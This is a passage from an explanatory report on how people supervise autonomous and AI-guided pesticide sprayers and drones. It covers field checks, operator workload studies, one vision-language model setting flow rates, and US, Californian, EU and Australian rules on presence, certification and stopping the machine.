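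Combining the two jobs lets the robot hit weeds while they are small, but it also removes the prescription map and the chance to review it. The farmer instead sets limits for wind speed, temperature and humidity. The robot checks these limits against weather data and readings from its own weather station, stops when conditions fall outside them, and resumes when conditions improve.

An automatic restart is convenient, but it depends on the farmer having set the right limits. Wind often drops in the evening, which is also when temperature inversions tend to form. A robot with only a maximum wind speed could stop on a breezy afternoon and restart in still air after sunset. Spraying dicamba then would violate at least two of the label's conditions. The farmer would also need to set a minimum wind speed and permitted spraying hours.

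A sprayed weed may take days to die, so a robot that returns the next morning could spray it again, even though many products require a wait between applications. Weather limits can't prevent this, so the software would need to record what it has sprayed at each spot and block further treatment there until the wait is over.

### A tractor that calls for help

Driverless tractors mostly till soil, but they show how a farmer can supervise a machine remotely. In TechRadar's *The rise of the autonomous farm*, a John Deere manager explains that a farmer can start the job from an app, watch live video and adjust the speed. Cameras cover the area all around the tractor, and a neural network determines within a fraction of a second whether the ground is safe to drive over. If the system detects an obstacle, poor work or a mechanical fault, it notifies the farmer, who can respond remotely.

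Having a tractor wait while a person checks a photograph of an obstacle suits tillage because the delay does little harm and the photograph usually shows whether the obstacle is a branch or a calf. Supervising a sprayer is harder because video may not show fine droplets crossing a fence, although it can show a blocked nozzle.

The supervisor may also be asleep when an alert arrives. TechTarget mentions an Illinois farm that runs its Deere tractor autonomously overnight. If the farmer sleeps through an alert from a tractor, the field is finished late, but a sprayer that keeps going after a missed alert could damage a neighbour's crop by morning. A sprayer working at night therefore needs either a supervisor on duty or a rule that it stops after every alert until someone answers.

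### How many machines can one person watch?

Makers and researchers differ on how many sprayers one operator can oversee. In *Meet GUSS, The Self-Driving Orchard Sprayer* (2019), the company put the practical maximum at eight to ten and said there was no technical limit. Washington State University's *Optimizing Autonomous Sprayers for Washington Orchards*, which describes tests of a different, eight-fan machine, only raises the possibility that one operator could oversee several.

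Researchers often use the fan-out model, which Bahodi, van Berkel and colleagues (2024), in *Show Me What's Wrong*, trace to Olsen and Wood. It needs two quantities. Neglect time is how long a machine can work before it needs attention, and interaction time is how long a person then spends on it. The maximum number of machines is

neglect time / interaction time + 1.

If a sprayer runs for 35 minutes and then needs five minutes of attention, one person can look after eight (35 / 5 + 1), but only if the machines need help one after another and the person moves constantly between them. Cummings and colleagues added to this calculation the time that machines wait while the person is busy elsewhere, working out what is going on, or deciding what to do. Bahodi and colleagues report that this lowered the number of vehicles one person could supervise by 36–67%. The same reduction would leave about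 three to five of the eight sprayers.

A supervisor can stagger refills because they are predictable, but faults are harder to plan for. If each of the eight sprayers needed help for an eighth of the time, at random, two or more would need it at once about a quarter of the time, even without counting time spent waiting for help. When the wind rises or the phone network fails, all eight need a decision in the same minute. No supervisor can handle that, so each machine has to be able to make itself safe.

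The staffing figures in GUSS's brochure are two workers for four sprayers and three for eight. That is fewer sprayers per worker than "eight per person" suggests, because someone has to bring water and chemicals. With a single sprayer, one worker drives to the pump and mixes the next load while monitoring the machine on a laptop. Nobody can watch a screen properly while driving or pouring pesticide, so the sprayer is unsupervised during those minutes.

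Experiments with simulated machines suggest how to design the screen, though they involved few people. Bahodi and colleagues asked novices to watch three or six robots on a map and correct any that left their routes. Another robot strayed every five seconds. When the screen showed explicit warnings, people were more likely to fixate on them. That helps only if the warnings are complete, and a spot sprayer gives no warning when it mistakes weeds for crop.

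Nunoo (2025), in *Assessment of Interface for Remote Supervision of Autonomous Agricultural Machines*, tested whether video helps people supervise a sprayer. Twenty people supervised a simulated sprayer in ten-minute trials, each with eight staged faults such as a blocked nozzle, a low tank or a boom at the wrong height. They identified faults more accurately when they had video of the booms as well as the usual indicators, but did not respond significantly faster. A real supervisor might wait hours for a fault, and people are worse at catching rare problems, so accuracy would probably be lower on a farm.

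Having an alarm matters more than which type it is. *Perception of bimodal warning cues during remote supervision of autonomous agricultural machines* (Ezeagba, Glazebrook and Mann, 2025) compared two types in a sprayer simulation with 25 people: a visual signal paired with a sound, and a visual signal paired with one that people could feel. In a quiet room, people responded faster to the pair that included the signal they could feel. With tractor noise in the background, response times did not differ significantly, and people noticed both types about equally well.

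### A language model that sets the flow rate

On most sprayers in use, a person sets the rate, or at least the rule for varying it. In *Context-Aware Adaptive Pesticide Spraying for Agricultural Robots under Changing Weather and Terrain*, Vu and Liu (2026) gave that decision to a vision-language model, which takes in pictures and text and answers in text. They used Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash to control a small tracked robot with a 20-litre tank.

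The model first sorted the numbered trees on a plain map into rows so that other software could draw a route between them. It then used camera pictures, the route, the wind speed and direction, the temperature, the humidity, the crop and the type of pesticide to choose a driving speed and a flow rate for each tree. The operator did not set the speed or flow rate by hand. The model did not choose the pesticide, and a separate program decided when the robot was close enough to a tree to spray.

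In the first task, Vu and Liu tested language models on 20 tree layouts, ten times each. The five best models all placed more than 91.9% of the trees in the correct row, compared with about 60% for two standard grouping methods.

For the second task, the researchers tested the robot at three different times in a woodland with 497 trees and a mango farm with 204. They placed water-sensitive paper, which changes colour where droplets land, among the leaves. When the model controlled the spraying, an average of 26.4% of the paper was covered, in separate droplets. Spraying at a fixed flow rate covered 61.7%, with so much overlap that liquid was likely to run off. A person could have prevented some of that by choosing a lower fixed rate. The study also claims less drift, but the samples came from the trees and not from the ground beyond them, and nobody counted pests before and after spraying.

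The reported speeds suggest a possible dosing problem in stronger wind. As the wind in the woodland rose from 2.3 to 3.5 metres a second, the robot slowed from 0.93 to 0.55 metres a second, while the flow stayed between about 2.7 and 3.0 litres a minute. If the nozzles spray for as long as a tree is in range, the slower robot would spray each tree for 69% longer and apply roughly 70% more pesticide. A person who looked only at the flow rates would miss this increase. The increase is an inference, because Vu and Liu report flow rates, not the amount that each tree received.

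The system had two checks. Fixed rules required the model to answer in a set format, with a tree number that existed and a command the hardware could carry out. A separate controller, running 100 times a second, kept the robot within eight centimetres of its route and steered it around obstacles. Neither check covered the dose per tree or the legal wind limit, and no person approved the plan. Vu and Liu found that slightly rewording the instructions did not significantly change the speed or flow. A tougher test would be to enter the wrong pesticide or disconnect the wind sensor and see whether the robot stops.

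Speed is less of an obstacle to human review here than on a large sprayer. In the row-sorting test, the model took about seven seconds to answer, so it suits planning rather than split-second control. A plan for 204 trees is short enough for a grower to check on a coloured map, especially if the map shows litres per tree and marks every value above the label's maximum.

### Before the pass

The first check is of the product in the tank. The person who mixes it should compare the container with the crop variety recorded for that field, and the machine could stay locked until someone has confirmed both. This is sound practice, but no trials show how many mistakes it prevents.

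Before each job, someone should also check the field boundary and the buffer zones, which are the strips along streams, houses or sensitive crops where the label forbids spraying. GUSS states that growers can save an orchard map and use it for the life of the orchard. The map of the rows may stay accurate that long, but a neighbour can plant grapes or build a house in the meantime.

The operator then enters the weather limits from the label. The SOLIX example shows why these should include any lower limits and times of day the label gives.

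The last step is to spray a test strip. Koenig Equipment advises first-time See & Spray users to start in a field with visible weeds, at moderate speed, and to check the nozzle patterns, the timing and how many targets the machine hits. A farmer can make this check more exact with stakes and dye, as in the five-state See & Spray study. The strip should include the smallest weeds that matter and the part of the field where the crop hides the most ground. The farmer should also look for needless spraying, which would leave dye on soil and crop plants with no weeds nearby.

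The farmer can test the sprayer on forty staked weeds and go ahead if it misses no more than four. A machine that misses 5% of such weeds would fail this test only about 5% of the time, and one that misses 20% would pass about 8% of the time. For a resistant weed, the farmer may want a larger sample and a stricter limit.

### During the pass

The most important limits should work independently of the classifier. A rule that shuts the nozzles when the wind exceeds 10 miles an hour needs a wind gauge and a valve, and it should apply regardless of the classifier's confidence score for a weed. A cap on the dose should work the same way, and it has to account for driving speed as well as flow rate. In Vu and Liu's system, such a cap could sit between the language model and the pump.

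Fixed rules can also limit what the supervisor does. In *Enhancing Precision Agriculture Through Human-in-the-Loop Planning and Control*, Deka, Phodapol and colleagues (2024) present a system in which a worker can change a robot's plan or take over the controls, while the software blocks any action that would break the task's rules. They demonstrated it in a real vineyard for jobs such as harvesting and pruning. On a sprayer, the same approach could prevent a hurried operator from opening the nozzles inside a buffer zone, but it should never block a command to stop.

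The following table gives a reasonable set of responses for a machine with nobody aboard.

| Event | What the machine does | Who restarts it |
|---|---|---|
| Weather outside the limits | Shuts the nozzles and waits | The software, after checking every limit again |
| Edge of a buffer zone | Shuts the nozzles that would reach it | The software, once past the zone |
| Lost connection | Shuts the nozzles after a few seconds, then stops | The supervisor, after reconnecting |
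| Person nearby | Shuts the nozzles and stops at once | Someone who has confirmed that the area is clear |
| Camera fault | Shuts the nozzles, or broadcasts if the product allows it | The supervisor, after someone has fixed the camera |
| Far more or less spraying than expected | Pauses and sends pictures | The supervisor, after looking at them |

There is evidence for only parts of this. Solinftec says SOLIX pauses for weather, and commercial sprayers already have a fallback for camera faults, but neither fact shows how reliably these functions work.

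The machine and the supervisor's computer can exchange a short message every second to detect a lost connection. The machine stops if several messages in a row fail to arrive. A short time limit is safer but causes more needless stops where the signal is poor. A second link helps in these places. In 2019, GUSS had a control van with a 60-foot radio mast that could serve as a backup for monitoring where phone coverage was weak.

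The supervisor also can't be relied on to spot a person on the video. Nunoo cites research by Green and colleagues in which the delay increased markedly with the resolution of the picture, and a supervisor with eight machines may be looking at another one. Sensors on the sprayer therefore have to detect people. Preventing collisions isn't enough, because an orchard sprayer's fan can blow droplets onto a worker in the next row, outside the machine's path. Before buying, a grower should ask how far to the side the sensors can detect people, and how often they miss someone who is crouching or half hidden by leaves.

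The last row of the table is a way to catch some of the classifier's errors. If a scout estimated that weeds cover a tenth of the field and the machine is spraying 1% or 60% of it, something is probably wrong. On a boom with several cameras, the software can also compare neighbouring cameras. If one detects no weeds for 200 metres while those beside it detect dozens, it is more likely to be dirty than to be passing over a weed-free strip.

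### After the pass

The as-applied record should be read the same day, while the farmer can still adjust the plan for the next field. It is more useful if it also includes the sensitivity setting, the software version, the weather readings and the time of every alert and restart. John Deere says that from 2027 its newest See & Spray machines will also record weed maps and crop plant counts on every pass. A drop in the crop plant count after spraying could be an early sign of injury, which someone would have to confirm on foot.

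The inspection needs at least two visits. On the day of spraying, dye or wet leaves show which staked weeds the machine hit. One or two weeks later, the inspector can see which weeds survived and any damaged crop plants. Without the stakes, the inspector can't tell a weed that the sprayer missed from one that came up afterwards. Broadcasting one strip of the field and comparing it with the rest, as in the AutoWeed trials, also helps. If the crop is yellow in both areas, the product or the weather is a more likely cause than the aim. If weeds survive only where the machine chose the targets, the classifier or its settings are probably the cause.

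The farmer should decide before the season what result would make them stop automatic spraying, because a bad result from an expensive machine is tempting to excuse. The right response depends on the type of failure.

- **Too many missed weeds.** Raise the sensitivity and repeat the test strip. If the sprayer fails again, broadcast that field.
- **Injured crop.** Stop, and find out whether the cause was the product or the aim. Switching to broadcast would spread the damage over the whole field.
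- **Spray outside the boundary.** Stop all the machines that use the same map or weather limits until someone has found the error.
- **An alert that nobody answered.** Run fewer machines per supervisor, or put a driver back in the cab.

These rules are sound practice, but nobody appears to have tested them as a set. The first has the best support, since the field trials showed that higher sensitivity leaves fewer small weeds unsprayed. A return to automatic spraying should require a new test strip in the field where the machine failed, because good results elsewhere would not show that the problem is gone.

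## When does the law require a person to decide or be present?

Setting weather limits, spraying a test strip and walking the field afterwards are good practice, but the law requires only some human checks. Pesticide, aviation, workplace and product-safety rules differ in whether they require a person to make a decision, hold a qualification, be in a certain place or be able to stop the machine. None of the rules in the table requires anyone to approve each plant before a nozzle opens.

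| Rule | Decide | Be qualified | Be present | Be able to stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US pesticide labels and certification | Whether product, time and place are lawful | Certificate for restricted products | Only if the label requires it | Not specified |
| US worker protection | When to suspend and resume | Training in the past 12 months | Not specified | Yes, immediately |
| US rules for spray drones | How to fly the job | Pilot, operator and pesticide credentials | Within sight of the drone | Yes, as pilot |
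| California rule on farm equipment | Not specified | Not specified | At the controls | Yes, from the controls |
| EU pesticide directive | Authority decides on aerial spraying | Training certificate | Not specified | Not specified |
| EU machinery regulation | When to start and stop | Not specified | No, but must be able to see the machine, if only on a screen | Yes, remotely |

Several rules can apply to the same machine at once. A drone pilot with every aviation permit still has to follow the pesticide label and keep people away from the spray.

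### Certified, but not necessarily in the field

US pesticide law sets stricter requirements for what people must know than for where they must be during spraying. For restricted-use pesticides, which EPA considers too hazardous for general use, a certified applicator must either apply the product or directly supervise the person who does. Under section 171.1 of the federal regulations, as reproduced by CustomsMobile (2017), only a person with a currently valid certification counts as a certified applicator. A robot therefore can't be one, and the farmer or contractor who sends it out remains responsible for using the product lawfully. EPA registers pesticides but does not license the classifiers that robots use to aim them.

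These rules also treat the uncertified helper as a person. EPA's *Pesticides; Certification of Pesticide Applicators* (2017) set a minimum age of 18 for certified private and commercial applicators and for the uncertified people they supervise. Members of a private applicator's immediate family can help from age 16, with some restrictions.

Unless the label requires more, the federal pesticide statute allows a certified applicator to directly supervise a competent person from elsewhere, as long as that person follows the applicator's instructions and the applicator is "available if and when needed." The certification rules also require that the person be trained and instructed for the job and be able to reach the applicator immediately. A certified applicator could therefore sit in an office while an employee loads and starts a spraying robot. An applicator who was asleep with their phone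 off would probably not count as available.

These rules fit less well when nobody stays with the machine. If a certified farmer starts the robot and goes home, there is no helper to supervise. The most natural reading is that the farmer is the applicator and has to meet every label condition from there.

A label can be stricter than the general rule. The dicamba conditions, for example, require training every year. Federal law does not require certification for products that are not classified as restricted, but states commonly license people who spray for hire.

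### The duty to suspend spraying

The clearest federal duty to stop is in the worker protection rules. eCFR's *Requirements for Protection of Agricultural Pesticide Handlers* (2015), in the version current on 6 August 2026, requires a handler to stop spraying immediately when anyone else is in the application exclusion zone, and not to resume until the zone is clear. A handler is someone who mixes, loads or applies pesticide, and the exclusion zone is an area that surrounds the equipment and moves with it.

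Under section 170.405, the zone extends 100 feet from the equipment for aircraft, air-blast orchard sprayers and fine droplets, and 25 feet for medium or larger droplets released more than 12 inches above the ground. A sprayer with a 120-foot boom and a 25-foot zone therefore needs a clear strip 170 feet wide. A robot whose cameras recognise people up to 10 metres (33 feet) away could cover the 25-foot zone, but would miss most of a 100-foot one.

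The duty has two exceptions that a person detector can't judge from an image. Trained and equipped handlers taking part in the application may be in the zone. The farm's owners and their immediate family may also stay there inside a closed building, but only if the owner has told the handler that nobody else is inside and that spraying should go ahead. A robot could store that permission in its job file, but somebody would have to ask the owner again before each spray, because a visitor may have arrived since the last one.

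Even when the zone is empty, the same rules require both the handler and the employer to make sure that spray does not touch workers or other people at any distance, either directly or through drift. They would break the rule if the wind carried droplets onto someone 150 feet away, even with a robot that shuts its nozzles whenever someone comes within 100 feet.

The text does not specify where the handler has to be. When nobody is aboard a sprayer, the handler is probably the remote supervisor, but "immediately" leaves little time for that person to receive an alert, check the screen and press a button. The machine therefore needs to stop by itself, which the rules neither require nor forbid.

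Other duties protect the people around the machine. Handlers must have access to the label throughout the work, and someone must check by sight or voice, at least every two hours, on any handler using a product marked with a skull and crossbones. A robot keeps the driver out of the spray, but a person still fills the tank, and the two-hour check still applies to that person. The rules don't require a similar check on the robot.

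### One pilot and three drones

Aviation law is stricter about presence. By default, one pilot flies one drone. The Federal Aviation Administration's *Dispensing Chemicals and Agricultural Products (Part 137) with UAS* explains that Part 137 of its rules covers spraying from any aircraft, including a drone. The Packer's *Three's A Crowd* lists a pesticide applicator's licence as a requirement in addition to the rules for the pilot and the spraying business.

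In 2024 the FAA granted the Texan drone maker Hylio an exemption that lets one pilot fly up to three drones of more than 55 pounds each, at night and without a visual observer, as long as they stay within the pilot's sight, according to NAAA's *Precedent-Setting Part 137 UAS Exemption Granted to Hylio* (2024). NAAA, the trade association for crewed agricultural aviation, had asked how the drones would detect and avoid its members' aircraft.

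The FAA's *Grant of Exemption* (2024) lists 21 provisions from which Hylio sought relief. One is section 137.42, which requires everyone aboard an agricultural aircraft to fasten a seat belt. Waiving it doesn't reduce safety, because Hylio's aircraft have no seats. Other provisions concern the pilot's knowledge and skill, so the FAA has to decide what a remote pilot needs to know instead.

The pilot of three drones may be very busy. The model in Hylio's petition carries eight gallons, and the company says it treats up to 50 acres an hour at one gallon an acre. At that rate each drone empties its tank in about ten minutes, so one of the three would land roughly every three minutes. Another worker can refill them, but the pilot must still watch each landing and take-off while the other two spray.

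The exemption applies only to flying the drones and does not change the exclusion zone. Drones count as aircraft, so the pilot must keep people 100 feet away from each one. At night, a pilot can easily see a drone's lights above tall corn without knowing that someone is walking between the rows.

Permission has also been slow to obtain. According to the FAA's *N 8900.741* (2025), applicants for a Part 137 certificate used to wait on a national list and had to petition for an exemption if their drone had no type certificate (the FAA's approval of an aircraft design). The agency has proposed a replacement, Part 108, for drones that fly beyond the pilot's sight.

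The proposal would shift much of the responsibility from the individual pilot to the operator's organisation. Jones (2026), in *FAA Transitions*, a briefing for state pesticide officials, explains that remote pilots would no longer need individual FAA certificates. The operator would train them under an approved programme, and an operations supervisor would have the final say over their training. FLYING's *Breaking Down the BVLOS Drone Proposal* reports that most farm work would need only a permit, while riskier operations would need a certificate, and that the FAA would judge plans to fly several drones case by case.

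The person permitted to fly a spray drone could be different from the person certified to apply pesticides. Suppose one operations supervisor oversees six remote pilots, and only the supervisor is a certified applicator. Jones asks how a state board should then verify who is certified, and who holds ultimate responsibility. The federal definition of direct supervision might allow this arrangement for restricted-use pesticides if the supervisor is available when needed, but a state could still require each pilot to hold a pesticide licence.

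Until the FAA's Part 108 rule takes effect, spray drones stay under Part 137 and the pilot has to be able to see them. The final rule went to the White House for review on July 10, 2026, and the FAA's legal deadline for issuing it is December 7. The rule would require crewed aircraft that do not broadcast their position to give way to drones in some circumstances, according to AVweb's *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule*. Jones, who owns a drone-spraying business and favours the change, expects one or two years of confusion while crewed aircraft and drones share the air under different rules.

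### What EPA's advisers recommended

In 2020, EPA asked an advisory group whether new farm machines required new pesticide rules. The Pesticide Program Dialogue Committee's 2021 *Emerging Agricultural Technologies Working Group Final Report* recommended keeping drones and robots under existing pesticide law. For drones, it advised EPA to first establish how far they are equivalent to crewed aircraft, and to collect new data on drift, residues, operator exposure and how well the treatments work.

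The group saw even less need for new rules on ground sprayers. It considered autonomous ones very similar to ordinary ones, except for where the person is. The droplets may be similar, since a nozzle at a given height and pressure produces the same spray with or without a driver. But the driver's location determines who can see a child at the field's edge, and the recommendation does not address this. The report also refers to what "the industry" is committed to, so the group's confidence in existing rules partly reflects the interests of companies that want to sell these machines.

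Its most useful proposal was a digital label that a machine could read and act on. The label could give a maximum wind speed, a dose limit and permitted spraying hours as data. The sprayer could load these limits when someone scans the container, and then block spraying from starting outside them. This would prevent the operator from copying a number wrongly or forgetting a lower wind limit.

A digital label would not entirely replace the person, because some conditions depend on what is growing in neighbouring fields. It would also have to match the label on the container.

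EPA's label conditions are still written for a human reader. In 2026, dicamba users must visit the product's website within seven days of spraying, and if a robot has no link to that site, its owner has to do this.

### California's operator at the controls

California has the strictest rule on presence. Section 3441(b) of its workplace safety code, which dates from the 1970s, requires self-propelled farm equipment moving under its own power to "have an operator stationed at the vehicular controls". Agri-Pulse's *Cal/OSHA's plan for driverless tractors meets stiff pushback* explains that the rule was meant to prevent rollovers and stop workers from jumping off moving machines, both of which had killed or injured people. A machine with nobody aboard removes both risks to the driver, but it can still run over other people.

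Section 3441 already has one narrow exception. An operator may walk beside a furrow-guided machine if it travels at no more than two miles an hour, the controls are within ten feet, and the operator has a good view of its path and of anyone nearby. This allows a person who can see and stop the machine to replace one who sits on it, but a field sprayer travelling at ten miles an hour is much too fast to qualify.

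In December 2021 Monarch Tractor, a Californian manufacturer, petitioned for a wider exception that would allow self-driving tractors to run without an operator on board (Berg, *Evaluation of Petition No. 596 to amend title 8 section 3441*). Monarch argued that the rule's wording was ambiguous. Cal/OSHA, the state's workplace safety agency, disagreed, and the Occupational Safety and Health Standards Board's *Proposed Petition Decision* quotes the agency's view that the rule is clear and covers autonomous equipment. The proposed decision called for more evidence before any change, including results from a temporary experimental variance that let Monarch test its tractors.

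The board denied the petition by a single vote in June 2022, according to Precision Farming Dealer's *Monarch Tractor's Petition for Updated Autonomous Tractor Regulations Denied*. Cal/OSHA later issued a memo that allows driverless vehicles if no workers are in the "zone of danger", which Agri-Pulse describes as essentially limiting robots to empty fields.

That limit hinders spraying less than most farm work. A harvesting robot may have to work among pickers, but federal law already requires a sprayer's operator to keep people out of the exclusion zone. A driverless orchard sprayer could therefore meet the memo's terms if the whole block is closed while it works. The person who refills the tank would have to wait until the sprayer had stopped.

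California's Occupational Safety and Health Standards Board convened an advisory committee on autonomous tractors in May 2025. The agenda included a talk by the state's pesticide regulator on autonomous equipment for applying pesticides (*Autonomous Agricultural Tractors Advisory Committee Meeting*, 2025). Cal/OSHA's subsequent plan for driverless machines met strong resistance, according to Agri-Pulse. Farm groups want a new regulation. Tim Bucher, whose company Agtonomy develops software for farm equipment makers, says in Western Livestock Journal's *Farm groups seek new autonomous tractor regulation* that the company operates freely in every other state.

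Driverless tractors are generally legal because most states have no rule like California's, but that doesn't show that a driverless sprayer is safe. Until the board adopts new wording, a California grower depends on Cal/OSHA's reading of the old rule, which is a weaker basis for buying an expensive machine than a revised regulation would be.

### A licensed adviser in California

California also generally requires anyone who recommends a pesticide for an agricultural use to be licensed as a pest control adviser. The licence requires relevant education, an exam and continuing training. The state's Food and Agricultural Code defines a recommendation as advice about a particular application on a particular property.

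The adviser has to put the recommendation in writing, sign and date it, and give the grower a copy before the application. The recommendation must identify the pest, the crop, the location, the product and the dose, and warn of possible damage. State regulations also require it to include the criteria the adviser used to decide that treatment was needed, and a certification that the adviser considered alternatives less harmful to the environment.

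These requirements affect software that drafts advice. An app that explains how armyworms damage maize gives general information, but a message telling a grower to apply a named insecticide to the north block tomorrow at a stated dose looks much more like a recommendation under the code. The law refers to a "person" who offers a recommendation, which could include the company behind the app, but a chatbot can't hold a licence or sign anything.

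A company could avoid the problem by having a licensed adviser review and sign each treatment recommendation before it goes out, which would put the adviser in the loop. But a signature is no better evidence of the quality of a review than a high approval rate is. The written criteria are more useful than the signature, because an adviser who has to record "three larvae per plant" needs a source for that number.

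Growers can still decide on treatments for their own land without an adviser. But to use pesticides that California classes as restricted materials, they need a permit from the county agricultural commissioner and usually have to give notice at least 24 hours before spraying. The commissioner can then inspect the site or stop the application. A grower using a robot that finds and sprays weeds in the same pass would have to give this notice for the field before the robot had found any weeds.

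### Trained users and restricted aircraft in Europe

The European Union's main law on pesticide use is Directive 2009/128/EC, which each member state implements through its own rules. It requires training and a system of certificates for professional users, distributors and advisers. Professional users include employers and equipment operators. The directive also requires regular inspection of sprayers, mainly of parts such as pumps, hoses and nozzles, so a sprayer could pass even if its classifier misses half the weeds.

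The EU bans aerial spraying in principle. A member state can allow it in special cases if there is no viable alternative or spraying from the air has clear advantages for health and the environment. The member state must approve the product for aerial use, and the operator needs a certificate. The directive's definition mentions only planes and helicopters, but national authorities have generally applied the restrictions to drones as well. The EPA advisory group noted that Germany and Switzerland, which is outside the EU, had approved drone spraying for certain steep vineyards and orchards, where a person spraying on foot faces a difficult climb and exposure to the spray.

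Aerial spraying in the EU needs a public authority's approval, but an official doesn't always have to decide on each application. The user submits a plan to the authority, then a request for each application under that plan, with the approximate time, the product and the amount. A member state may treat a request as approved if the authority doesn't answer within a set period. Under such a rule, the official is on the loop for each application by Baum and Laux's test, because the spraying goes ahead if nobody acts.

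The European Commission has tried twice to relax the ban for drones. A regulation it proposed in 2022 would have let member states exempt some drones, but the European Parliament rejected it in 2023 and the Commission withdrew it. In December 2025 the Commission proposed easier rules for drone spraying as part of a wider package on food and feed safety. The 2009 restrictions continue to apply unless Parliament and the member states adopt that change and it takes effect.

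### A supervisor in machinery law

The EU's machinery regulation, 2023/1230, applies from 20 January 2027 and deals with remote supervision more directly than any of the American rules. It defines autonomous mobile machinery as machinery that can perform its essential safety functions without an operator's constant involvement. Where relevant, the manufacturer must provide a supervisory function that lets a person receive information and alerts remotely.

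The supervisor must be able to start and stop the machine remotely, or move it to a safe position and state. These commands may work only when the supervisor can see the machine's movement and working area, either directly or indirectly (by video link, for example), and when the machine's protective devices are working. The machine must warn the supervisor of dangerous situations that need intervention. It must not be able to operate when the supervisory function is off.

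Video may not show spray drift, so a remote supervisor could see that a sprayer is moving safely without knowing whether it is spraying safely. The supervisory commands also do not include changing the spray rate, so a manufacturer that lets someone change it remotely may have to treat that person as an operator. The regulation separately requires that operators of pesticide machinery be able to monitor the application and stop it immediately.

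The regulation also governs the design of machines rather than their staffing on farms. It requires the manufacturer to give a supervisor the means to see and stop the sprayer, but it does not limit how many sprayers one person may supervise or require that person to watch the screen. Workplace law and the manufacturer's instructions have to cover both.

### Does the AI Act apply to a sprayer?

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act has the most detailed list of what a human overseer should be able to do. The person must be able to understand the system's limits, stay alert to automation bias, disregard or override the system's output, and stop the system. But the article covers only high-risk systems, which probably excludes most weed classifiers.

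Under the EU AI Act, an AI system can be high-risk because of its purpose. The listed purposes include hiring, border control and exam grading, but not spraying weeds. A system can also be high-risk if it is a product, or a safety component of a product, and certain EU product laws require an independent body to assess that product.

Software that stops the machine when it sees a person is a much stronger candidate than a weed classifier, because its failure could injure someone. The machinery regulation also requires independent assessment of some safety components that use machine learning, though it is arguable whether its phrase "self-evolving behaviour" covers a detector that the maker trained once and then froze. A classifier that only identifies pigweed normally has no safety function. If it aims a herbicide that kills the crop, someone might argue that its failure endangers property,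 which the Act's original definition of a safety component included. The classifier would still have to meet the condition about independent assessment.

How Article 14 applies also depends on which of the Act's two lists of product laws covers the product. It applies directly to high-risk systems under the first list, while for the second the EU has to write similar requirements into the product law itself. The rules for approving agricultural tractors are on the second list. Machinery was originally on the first, so a manufacturer has to check which list it is on in the Act as amended in 2026. If machinery has moved to the second list, a robot sprayer's person detector would have to meet Article 14's requirements only once machinery law adopted them.

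The amendments also postponed the duties. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 and, for AI built into regulated products, 2 August 2028. So no sprayer has to comply with Article 14 in the 2027 season, whichever list it is on.

The Act requires organisations that use high-risk systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, a requirement that machinery law lacks. If Article 14 does eventually apply, a large farm or spraying contractor will have to name a supervisor for the person detector and give that supervisor the power to stop the job.

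### Australia's voluntary code

In Australia, Grain Producers Australia, the Tractor and Machinery Association and the precision-farming group SPAA chose guidance over a fixed rule about where the operator sits. In 2021 they published a voluntary code of practice for field machinery with autonomous functions. The code is meant to help farmers and manufacturers meet their general legal duty to reduce workplace risks as far as is reasonably practicable.

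Under this approach, a farmer starts with the site and the task. They consider who could enter the field, how to keep people out, who is supervising, and what to do in an emergency. An isolated wheat paddock behind a locked gate might need only a remote supervisor, while a vineyard beside a public path might need someone on site, a distinction California's rule does not make.

The drawback of this flexibility is that a farmer who underestimates how often walkers use the path will write a plan that looks complete but is wrong, and there may be no inspector to notice. A voluntary code is also harder to enforce than a rule requiring someone in the driver's seat, which an inspector can check by looking. Australian states have their own rules on who may use farm chemicals, so the code does not replace the qualification needed to spray.

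### What could replace a driver's senses?

Many of these rules implicitly depend on someone near the nozzles who can see, smell and feel what is happening. An instrument is better than a driver for some tasks, but in others the driver notices things that no sensor on the machine would detect.

| What has to be noticed | How a driver notices it | What could stand in | What it could miss |
|---|---|---|---|
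| A person in the exclusion zone | Looks around | Cameras and radar that cover the whole zone | Someone behind leaves |
| Wind outside the limits | Feels gusts, reads a gauge | A wind sensor on the machine | Different wind at the fence |
| A temperature inversion | Sees dust or smoke hang near the ground | Thermometers at two heights | An inversion that starts elsewhere in the field |
| A sensitive crop downwind | Recognises vines over the fence | An up-to-date crop map | A crop planted since the last update |
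| A leaking hose | Smells the product or sees a puddle | Pressure and flow sensors | A slow drip |

Judging wind speed is the easiest human task to automate. A driver in a closed cab hardly feels the wind, and nobody can reliably tell nine miles an hour from eleven by feel. A sensor can log the speed every second, which also gives an inspector a record to check.

A person's sense of smell is harder to replace, but the law already doesn't rely on it alone. The federal worker protection rules require handlers to change respirator cartridges at the first odour, taste or irritation, but they also set time limits in case the handler notices nothing. The people who mix and load the product still need this protection when the sprayer has no driver. A comparable rule for the machine could require a hose inspection after a fixed number of hours as well as after a pressure alarm.

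The duty to suspend spraying is the hardest to transfer to a remote person, because the sprayer keeps moving while that person reacts. If a sprayer moves at 5 metres a second towards someone walking towards it at 1.4, the gap between them closes at 6.4 metres a second. An automatic system that takes half a second to shut the nozzles has to detect the person about 11 metres away to stop spraying before they enter a 25-foot (7.6-metre) zone. If a supervisor needs ten seconds to receive the alert, look at the video and respond, the cameras have to detect the person about 72 metres away.

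An orchard sprayer is slower but has a larger zone. At 1.5 metres a second, with a 100-foot zone and the same ten-second response, it would need to detect a person walking towards it from about 60 metres away, and trees would often block the view at that distance. Automatic detection within half a second reduces the distance to about 32 metres. That is still a long way to see through leaves, so the grower may have to close the block and check the entrances as well.

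A regulator could turn this calculation into a test. A rule could require the sprayer to shut its nozzles before a person walking from any direction reaches the exclusion zone, with the crop at full height, instead of specifying where the operator must sit. The same test could apply to a driver, a remote supervisor or an automatic detector. Some drivers might fail it too, particularly at night or with a wide boom behind the cab.

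## Who is responsible when the machine sprays wrongly?

A sprayer can stay clear of people and within every weather limit and still kill a strip of healthy crop, because the duties to be present and to stop do not cover how well the software distinguishes beet seedlings from weeds. Such an error may give rise to four kinds of responsibility, which can fall on different people.

| Kind of responsibility | Who raises it | What it usually depends on |
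|---|---|---|
| Penalty under pesticide law | A state or federal regulator | Whether the applicator broke a label condition |
| Compensation | A neighbour, worker or customer | Whether carelessness or a defective product caused the harm |
| Contract claim | The farmer or the supplier | What the two agreed |
| Moral blame | Anyone | Whether a person could have foreseen and prevented the harm |

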